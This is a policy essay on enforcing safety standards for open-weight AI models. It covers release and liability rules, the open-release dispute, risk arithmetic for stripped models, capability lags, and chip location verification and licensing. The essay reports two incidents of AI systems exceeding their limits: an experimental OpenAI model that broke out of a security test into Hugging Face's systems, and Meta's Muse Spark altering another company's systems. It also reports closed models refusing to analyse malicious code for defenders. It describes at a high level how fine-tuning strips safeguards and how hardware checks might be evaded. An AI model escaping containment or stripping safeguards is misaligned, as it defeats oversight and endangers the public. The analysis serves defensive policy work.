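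The Chinese government could supply the missing enforcement. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press notes that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider GLM-5.2 or other recent releases an unacceptable risk. Officials may be changing their minds. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a move towards free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

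If this happens, China will have a strong basis for open-weight safety that requires no new hardware. But it would work only if every capable developer held back every dangerous model, because nobody can undo a release.

### Rules for distributors and hosts

A government can still act against the companies that distribute or run a model after its weights are public. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the United States should ban models that fail a safety assessment. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or use a model on rented servers, and MacCarthy points out that American law can reach both kinds of company.

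The usual objection is that a model's weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child pornography even though some people still get them, and that driving a dangerous model underground would make it much less attractive to ordinary users.

The size of the leading models strengthens MacCarthy's case. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive and could be downloaded over a 100-megabit home connection in about a day and a half. But running it well takes far more memory than a home computer has, so most users rent access. Willison found nine companies offering it through OpenRouter alone. A government could require such companies to run a filter around the model or watch for suspicious requests, which would restore some control over an open-weight model.

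The approach is weaker for small models that run on a laptop, and for hosts in countries that don't cooperate. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are the real difficulty and hopes for an agreement with China. A well-funded group could also buy its own servers. Even a partial barrier is not yet in place, because the voluntary American safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy cites Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a badly configured security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from review just because its weights will be public.

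### Liability for people who modify models

Governments could also make people who alter a model responsible for the harm it causes. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A company that sold a chatbot after stripping its safeguards could have to compensate people the chatbot injured. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, probably including many of the stripped models that hobbyists post online.

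The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies a general-purpose model should count as the provider of a new one if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold makes sense for a company that rebuilds a model, but someone who spends $200 to remove its refusals uses far too little computing power to reach it.

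China's rules make the provider of a public AI service responsible for what the model produces, and regulators can fine or suspend the provider. The rules apply to a business that hosts a model in China with its safeguards removed, but not to a person abroad who downloads the weights.

Liability deters people who can be identified and have something to lose. It should discourage companies from selling models with their safeguards removed, much as fines can discourage businesses from selling software that disables a truck's emission controls. It won't deter someone who posts such a model anonymously, or someone planning a mass killing, who already risks far worse than a lawsuit.

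### The dispute over open release

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, and some US officials reportedly considered banning Chinese models. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and many other companies then signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open weights.

The companies argue that open models let small firms and universities use advanced AI cheaply and keep control of their own data. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

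Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In its July statement, the company said it had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little for safety, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. It asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, action against large-scale distillation, and tighter controls on chips. It said the testing would have to be global and include China.

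Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while several of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which people run open ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that because Anthropic sells to the American government and military, its worry about China is about which state has the capability. This may be sound American policy without being an argument about safety. In June, Anthropic complained that the government was restricting an ability that other models already offered. The Next Web pointed out that the letter's signatories say much the same about restrictions on open weights.

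The substantive disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ between fields. A company that finds a hole in its software can often release a fix within days. Anthropic fears that defending is much harder in biology, because an attacker might use a model to produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. Rules that treat each field separately, as DeepSeek's ratings do, therefore make more sense than a single rule for all open models. They could let companies publish a strong programming model while requiring them to leave out detailed knowledge of viruses.

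In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the United States compete by supplying safer open models. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met set safety and performance standards. Federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would favour secure American open ones. Hedlin also suggests that the leading closed developers sell others the right to train on their models' outputs.

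A safer open model would do little to stop a determined attacker, because dangerous ones are already in circulation. It could still matter a great deal for everyone else, because developers build new models on old ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro both build on Alibaba's Qwen. If the most popular base model had never learned how to make a weapon, the models built on it would start without that knowledge too. A safety standard could spread this way without enforcement, as long as the base model was good and cheap enough for people to choose it.

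### Countries that rely on other people's models

Most countries have no leading AI developer of their own. If China closes its best models, they could be left choosing between hosted services from two foreign powers, either of which could cut them off. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 piece from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is about how this would affect their independence. ChinaTechNews expects that under DeepSeek's policy, overseas users may be able to use its strongest models only through the company's own service, and to run only older or less risky ones themselves.

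Open-weight models appeal to these countries mainly because nobody can withdraw them, which also means that nobody can repair their safeguards. After the June shutdown, the founder of the South Korean company Upstage called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible. A government that thinks this way has a reason to resist any safety standard that depends on foreign custody, however well the standard works.

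As a compromise, a country could host a foreign model in its own data centres, under a contract that keeps the weights private and the safeguards on. The foreign developer could no longer switch the model off at will, and the public still couldn't remove its safeguards. But the developer would have to trust the host government not to remove them for its own purposes, and a contract alone would give the developer no way to check.

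## How much removal a safety standard can tolerate

Hosting, network checks, release rules and liability can each keep safeguards on many models, but even with all four, some models would lose theirs. How much of this a safety standard can tolerate depends on the kind of harm.

### Harms that add up

Oil pollution is the sum of what many ships discharge. If 2 per cent of equally polluting tankers ignore a rule and the rest obey it fully, the rule still prevents 98 per cent of the pollution.

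Real offenders are probably worse than average, because the ships with the most waste save the most by dumping it. Suppose the 2 per cent each discharge ten times as much oil as an ordinary tanker would without the rule. For every 98 units that the other tankers would have discharged, the offenders discharge 20. The rule then prevents 98 units out of 118, or 83 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

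Spam, petty fraud and abusive messages add up in much the same way, so there will be less of all three if most people's models refuse to help with them. But someone with a stripped model can run it as often as they can afford to, while a tanker can discharge only the oil it carries. One fraud gang might send more messages than thousands of ordinary users, so the number of stripped copies is a poor measure of the harm they do.

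### Harms that one user can cause alone

Now take an invented example in which a million people have a copy of a model, and 20,000 of the copies lose their safeguards. Each stripped copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leading to a disaster, such as a deliberately released pandemic. If the copies are independent of one another, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%

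With only 200 stripped copies, it is about 0.2 per cent.

The standard reduces the harm here by the same proportion as it did with the oil. If all million copies lost their safeguards, we would expect ten disasters a year. If only 20,000 did, we would expect 0.2 a year, a fall of 98 per cent. That reduction would leave a sea fairly clean of oil, but here it would still mean a man-made pandemic every five years on average, which would be a catastrophe. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 86 per cent. To keep the yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, no more than 100 copies could lose their safeguards, so 99.99 per cent would have to keep them.

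The 1 in 100,000 figure is made up, and the estimated danger depends heavily on it. If the true figure were 100 times lower, 20,000 stripped copies would be no more dangerous than 200 are in the example.

### Who removes the safeguards

The example also assumes that every copy with its safeguards removed is equally dangerous, but the people who most want to do harm are the most likely to remove them.

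Suppose all the danger comes from 20 of the million users, each of whom has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a disaster with a stripped model. If users lost their safeguards at random, the 2 per cent without them would include, on average, fewer than one of these 20, and the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 0.4 per cent. If all 20 deliberately remove their safeguards, the chance is 18 per cent again. Persuading the other 19,980 people without safeguards to restore them would raise compliance from 98 to 99.998 per cent but wouldn't reduce the danger.

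So compliance figures can be very misleading for this kind of harm. They can also overstate the danger, since many people who download a stripped model probably just dislike being refused. A standard has to stop those 20 people in particular, and making removal harder won't do that if they can download a copy that someone else has already stripped.

### Harms that need a lot of compute

Some harms require much more than one copy of a model on one computer. A group that wanted to train a more capable model of its own, or run tens of thousands of agents at once, would need a data centre. Thousands of laptops running copies without safeguards would make little difference to this risk, which depends on the organisations with data centres. There are far fewer of these, and they are easier to find.

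However, a harm may not stay in this category. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. An ability that needs a data centre today may therefore soon need only a good gaming computer. That could put harms that need just one very capable model within a single user's reach, though running many agents at once will still take many chips.

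### How far open models are behind

Even if a standard can't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, it might delay their spread. How long the delay lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on an index of general ability to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind in December.

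AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking comes from two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

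A later estimate of the lag is slightly longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, instead compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete.

| Ability | Lag | Estimate |
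|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, average of the leading open models | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry, October 2026 |
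| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

The gap can vary greatly between abilities. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind in general ability, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known security holes in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

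Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions. Single tests can also mislead. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but Lee and Barry's broader index put GLM-5.3 at least six months behind the leaders.

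None of these figures measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. That omission matters because a single user might do the most harm with biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that leading models already outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If open models follow within a year, as they have in other areas, they either have these abilities now or soon will.

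### What defenders can do in six months

A lag is useful because defenders can use a powerful closed model before attackers can use an equally powerful open one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later.

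After defenders find a security hole, someone must write a fix, send it out and get people to install it. If this takes four months and attackers are six months behind defenders, the fix is in place two months before attackers can use the hole. If it takes eight months, attackers have two months to use it.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. This was a controlled test, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that the browser has over 200 million users. Defenders could reduce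 this danger by sending out fixes as soon as they publish them. A longer lag between closed and open models wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacks start from the fixes.

In biology, where a vaccine can take years, a lag of months gives defenders little of the time they need, but it still postpones the risk. In the example with an 18 per cent yearly chance of disaster, a six-month delay avoids about a 10 per cent chance of disaster. This benefit comes only once, and the risk then continues at 18 per cent a year unless someone has used the time to build a defence.

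A developer can lengthen the delay by holding back its weights. Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, to test and strengthen its safety controls. Two weeks is enough time to run some tests, but hardly enough for the world's software companies to repair their products.

### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the chance of harm with the release minus the chance of harm without it. The baseline should be what attackers already have, including search engines, other open models and hosted models they can jailbreak. Defenders of open release often say that critics instead compare the model with a world in which nobody has anything like it.

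The same reasoning applies to countries. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would stop criminals elsewhere from getting comparable models. Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would increase the danger, because less safe Chinese models would take over the market.

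Open models also help defenders, so the marginal risk of releasing one could be negative. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed commercial American models, but their safeguards led them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model.

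The argument is sound within limits, but it depends heavily on which model Kimi K3 is compared with. Kimi K3 looks harmless next to the best American models, which got much further in the simulated attack. However, the testers had turned off those models' outer safeguards, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal, the relevant comparison is with the best model that will help, which in July was probably GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's release did add to what criminals could do, because it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

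A cheaper model can also add risk, even if it is no more capable. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. When harm accumulates across attempts, a criminal who can make about 45 attempts for the price of one may be a much bigger problem.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal groups gain most from an agent that can help with every stage of their work without anyone else being able to watch. A hosted model might be better at each task, but its provider could notice what the groups were doing and close the account.

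Tests at release may also understate what a model will eventually do. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall, says much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it use files and run code. People can keep improving that software for years after the weights come out. AISI did little to tune its set-up to the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

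Finally, the argument that "someone else will release it anyway" is much stronger for one developer than for all of them together. Developers who decide separately face the prisoners' dilemma again, which a common standard is meant to solve. Stoica's doubt is reasonable while capable developers remain outside the standard, but it doesn't show that a standard covering all of them would be pointless.

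The marginal-risk argument is convincing for the many models that are clearly weaker than the best open one, but much less convincing for a model that would surpass it. Only a few releases a year are therefore likely to need strict control, which helps anyone writing a standard.

### Evidence of misuse

Much of the 2026 research on dangerous open models measures what attackers could do with them rather than what attackers have done. The Firefox attacks took place in a controlled test. Soon after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' fears that the model would make advanced hacking cheaper. Based on simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

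Simulations also leave out some of the difficulties of a real attack. The network that Kimi K3 broke into had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through. AISI and CAISI conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone had given it a way in.

Misuse of open models is hard to count. A company that hosts a model can look through its records for misuse, and Saxe cites Anthropic's published accounts of hackers using AI agents. Nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Published cases will therefore tend to involve hosted models, even if criminals prefer open ones.

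In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. In the invented example, with an 18 per cent chance of disaster each year, the chance of getting through three years without one is about 55 per cent, so a few years without disaster would be weak evidence of safety. Models have also become much more capable since July 2025. For common harms such as fraud, a lack of victims would be better evidence, because a serious problem should produce many.

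### Where near-universal adoption is enough

A standard against spam, petty fraud and abuse can succeed even if some people ignore it. Governments can judge it by how much harm remains and concentrate on the heaviest offenders.

Hacking is a mixed case. The harm from most thefts and break-ins adds up over many incidents, and companies can repair their software, so it helps to keep safeguards on most models and hold the most capable ones back for some months. But a single group could do enormous damage by attacking a power grid or a hospital system. Near-universal adoption of safeguards isn't enough to prevent such an attack unless defenders have already fixed the holes the group would need.

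Partial compliance is even less adequate for preventing engineered pandemics. If one copy of a model with its safeguards removed could give a small group the help it lacks, raising compliance among ordinary users would do little to reduce the risk. A standard would have to keep that ability out of published models altogether, or other defences would have to stop the group at a later stage.

For harms that need a large data centre, home users can ignore the standard without doing much damage. But for the standard to work, nearly all the organisations with enough computing power would have to follow it, including any that try to avoid detection.

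## What chips and data centres can and cannot enforce

A hardware standard could most easily be enforced on organisations with large data centres, since outsiders can find and count their chips. Chips can provide fairly good evidence of where computing happens and how much, but not of whether a model would refuse to help someone make a weapon.

Proposals range from checking which country a chip is in to building chips that run only approved models. Of the proposals that involve the chip itself, only location checks have come close to becoming law in the United States.

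### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means checking remotely where a chip is. In the most common proposal, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old reply.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment and the signing of the number both add delay.

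An owner can delay the reply, but this can only make the chip seem farther away. Suppose a company may sell chips to Malaysia but not to China, and the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. China's Hainan island is nearly 1,900 km away, so a chip there can't reply in less than about 19 ms. A 10 ms reply rules out China. If the owner delays the reply to 100 ms, it shows only that the chip is within 10,000 km, a range that includes China. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat such a wide range as a sign of tampering.

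The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply took less than about 1.4 ms. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must be within the distance limit set by each one.

A system can estimate a chip's location more tightly by comparing each reply with the usual delays on the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an owner with an unusually fast private line can then make a chip seem closer than it is. Timing is still harder to fake than satellite positioning, which IAPS says someone can fool with about $200 of equipment, and which often doesn't work inside data centres.

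All of this assumes that the signing key stays on the chip. If someone copied the key to a small device in Kuala Lumpur, the device could answer the landmark while the chip worked in another country. James Petrie, a computer security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is directly on the chip, where it is very hard to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might still extract it. They propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, which they did with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

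The chip must also be switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a smuggler's data centre or still in storage.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough study of these checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It assessed how accurate, secure and repeatable each method was, and whether regulators could verify the results.

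In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, co-author Jacob Feldgoise explains to Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip all fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

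CSET therefore prefers a central timing system, with inspectors to investigate suspicious results. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers and make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends letting companies try different methods before the government chooses one.

CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also finds significant shortcomings, which it thinks have had too little attention. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which criticises the proposal, draws on CSET's report to point out that some export-controlled chips lack the secure area needed to sign replies and that chips can lose their connection. It adds that smugglers could place chips where the timing is ambiguous,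 such as near a border.

Cost estimates for chip location verification vary widely. IAPS put a software-based system at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS as saying that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. R Street gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 servers, and even 39 would cost nearly $1 million a year at that price. The lower estimate therefore probably requires a smaller network or rented servers.

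All of these sums are small compared with the price of the chips. AI Frontiers describes a smuggling case in which about 8,000 chips were worth $300 million, or $37,500 each. At that price, running the most expensive network for a year would cost about as much as 330 chips. The government would also have to pay people to follow up the leads, and AI Frontiers calls the responsible agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, "sorely underfunded".

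### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House a few days later. The bills would require companies to verify that advanced chips sent abroad have not gone to forbidden destinations.

The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require anything new in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version allows a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and periodic inspections count. The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

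Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners can prepare for periodic inspections and that the deadlines are too long. The May 2025 bill gave 180 days for the basic requirement, but the committee's version gives a year. The department would have two years from the Act's passage to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them.

The chip industry has opposed the Act from the start. In July 2025, trade associations called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full feasibility review. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, calls part of this objection a catch-22, because the associations want proof that tracking works at a global scale before Congress can require it.

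Nvidia's engineers may be less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a November 2026 interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement it. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster supports the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But his account is plausible, since researchers have already demonstrated timed replies on Nvidia's H100 chips.

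Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that tracking was not feasible at scale. The demonstrations weaken that claim, although a few working chips don't show that a global system would work. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip can stay in Singapore, where it should be, while someone in another country uses it remotely.

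Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China. The slate probably includes the Act, which Congress had not yet passed.

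### What a chip can sign for

Timed replies depend on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity or what it is running. IAPS compares this to mobile networks checking a phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced chips can already prove their identity through attestation.

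Attesting to a chip's workload, meaning what it is running, is harder. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the system hashes each piece of software as it loads, the chip can sign a list of the hashes. In principle, the list could include hashes of a model's weights and the filter around them.

If a regulator had tested a model and approved its safeguards, a data centre could use a hash of the model's weights to prove that it was running the approved version. But the hash alone provides no evidence about how the model behaves, because a model without safeguards has a hash too. Jailbreaking doesn't change the weights, so the hash would stay the same even while the model helped someone plan an attack.

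The technology also makes supervision harder. R Street explains that chip makers designed the secure area to protect customers' data from other software and from cloud companies those customers don't trust. A customer can use it to prove which program is running while hiding everything the program does.

### Meters and licences that expire

A meter on a chip would measure how much computing the chip does. Regulators could use these measurements to enforce rules about large training runs. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

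An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers often use for training. If it averages 40 per cent of that, it does about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take 800 of these chips a year, or 9,600 of them a month. A regulator can't detect a training run of that size from one chip, so it would have to add up the figures from many chips and know which ones were working together.

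A simple count of operations also doesn't distinguish training a model from using it. A company might perform 10²⁵ operations to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' ordinary questions. Other evidence, such as how much data the chips exchange, could help tell them apart, but the more detail a meter records, the more it reveals about the owner's business.

A licence goes further by limiting what the chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments might want this if the risks became serious or they trusted the buyer less. Under one approach, offline licensing, the chip would receive a signed allowance and need a new one when it ran out. The chip could work without a permanent internet connection.

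IAPS mentions slowing the connections between chips as a milder penalty when regulators can't verify where the chips are. This would mostly affect large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. Reuters reported on an earlier plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Newsroom America, Foster now intends in the new year to propose licences for operating advanced chips.

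A well-designed licence has low separability, because an owner who breaks the rule is left with a chip that is useless or much slower, even if nobody notices the violation. This holds only if the owner can't remove the licence check and keep the chip running at full speed.

### Chips that run only approved models

A chip could go further and run a model only if the weights carried a regulator's signature. Game consoles are similarly meant to run only games their maker has signed, but people have found ways to run unsigned games on many of them.

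Chips that run only signed models would deal with removal and forking more directly than any other hardware mechanism. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the old signature would no longer match and the chips wouldn't run the altered model. Publishing the altered model would help only people whose chips don't check signatures.

AI chips are useful because they can run almost anything, which makes it hard to limit them to approved models. Running a model involves a huge number of multiplications, much like computing a weather forecast. Someone could present an unapproved model as another kind of program, so the chip would have to restrict other programs too. Researchers would need permission for every experiment, and a hospital that fine-tuned a model to write medical notes would need a new signature after each change.

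Restricting chips to approved model weights might work in a data centre that runs a few finished models for the public, but it seems unworkable in laboratories, which create and change models all day. Even where it worked, users could still jailbreak the approved models.

### Inspectors and cloud providers

Inspectors can check some things that chips can't report. They can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and see whether a building has more power and cooling than its declared equipment needs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for data centres that stay offline for security, because their chips can't respond to the landmark servers used to verify location.

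Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 and the owner has secretly moved 500 elsewhere. If inspectors choose 60 entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Physical inspection works only if the owner can't borrow chips for the day or predict which ones the inspectors will ask for. Rehman therefore wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Video is a weaker substitute because, as IAPS notes, owners could stage the inspection or use AI to fake the footage.

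Cloud providers are well placed to check customers who rent chips, because they know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A large training run is hard to hide by dividing it among many providers, because the chips need fast connections to one another. A customer could rent through shell companies, so the provider has to find out who controls the account.

American export rules now cover some remote use of chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a November rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, explains that the rule is meant to limit China's remote use of advanced computing. Location checks alone couldn't limit this use, since the chips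 never enter China.

A cloud provider usually can't tell from a job's size whether it is harmful. A $200 job could be a student's project or an attempt to remove a model's refusals. The provider could inspect the customer's files, but that would considerably reduce the customer's privacy. It also wouldn't work if the customer used the chip's secure area to hide them.

### Rules about compute and rules about behaviour

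Most of these mechanisms can support a rule about compute, such as where chips may be or how much training a company may do without permission. A safety standard for models usually governs how a model behaves. Hardware can support that kind of rule only if someone has tested the model and the hardware then prevents anyone from altering or replacing the tested version. The table shows the difference for five possible rules.

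| Rule | What hardware could contribute |
|---|---|
| These chips must stay in Malaysia | Timed replies, with inspectors to follow up |
| Nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations for training without telling the regulator | Meters, if nearly all large data centres have them |
| This data centre may run only a tested model | Attestation, or chips that run only signed weights |
| The model must refuse to help make a weapon | Nothing directly, because people have to test the model |
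| Nobody may run a stripped copy at home | Nothing, unless home computers also enforce the rule |

This limitation is more serious than the comparison with oil tankers suggests. Ballast tanks directly prevent pollution, but a chip's location does not control what a model does. A licensed, metered chip whose location is known exactly could still run a model with no safeguards.

Hardware can still support behaviour rules indirectly. If governments know who has enough computing power to train a leading model, they know whose models to test before release. This makes the release rules discussed earlier easier to enforce, though testers must still assess the quality of the safeguards.

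### What falls below the threshold

Rules about large amounts of compute miss the fine-tuning that removes safeguards. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one two-millionth of the European threshold. This is equivalent to running one H100 for about three hours.

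Even retraining a model on knowledge that its developer had filtered out can take very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about biological threats. By the same formula, this took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/800,000 of the threshold.

A regulator could lower the threshold, but a threshold low enough to cover removing a model's refusals would also cover almost any serious use of an AI chip. Nearly every customer would need permission, and the regulator would still have to work out which ones had bad intentions.

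Fixed thresholds also become less useful over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and distillation lets them build on work that another company has already paid for. To cover the same abilities, the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more organisations under the rule.

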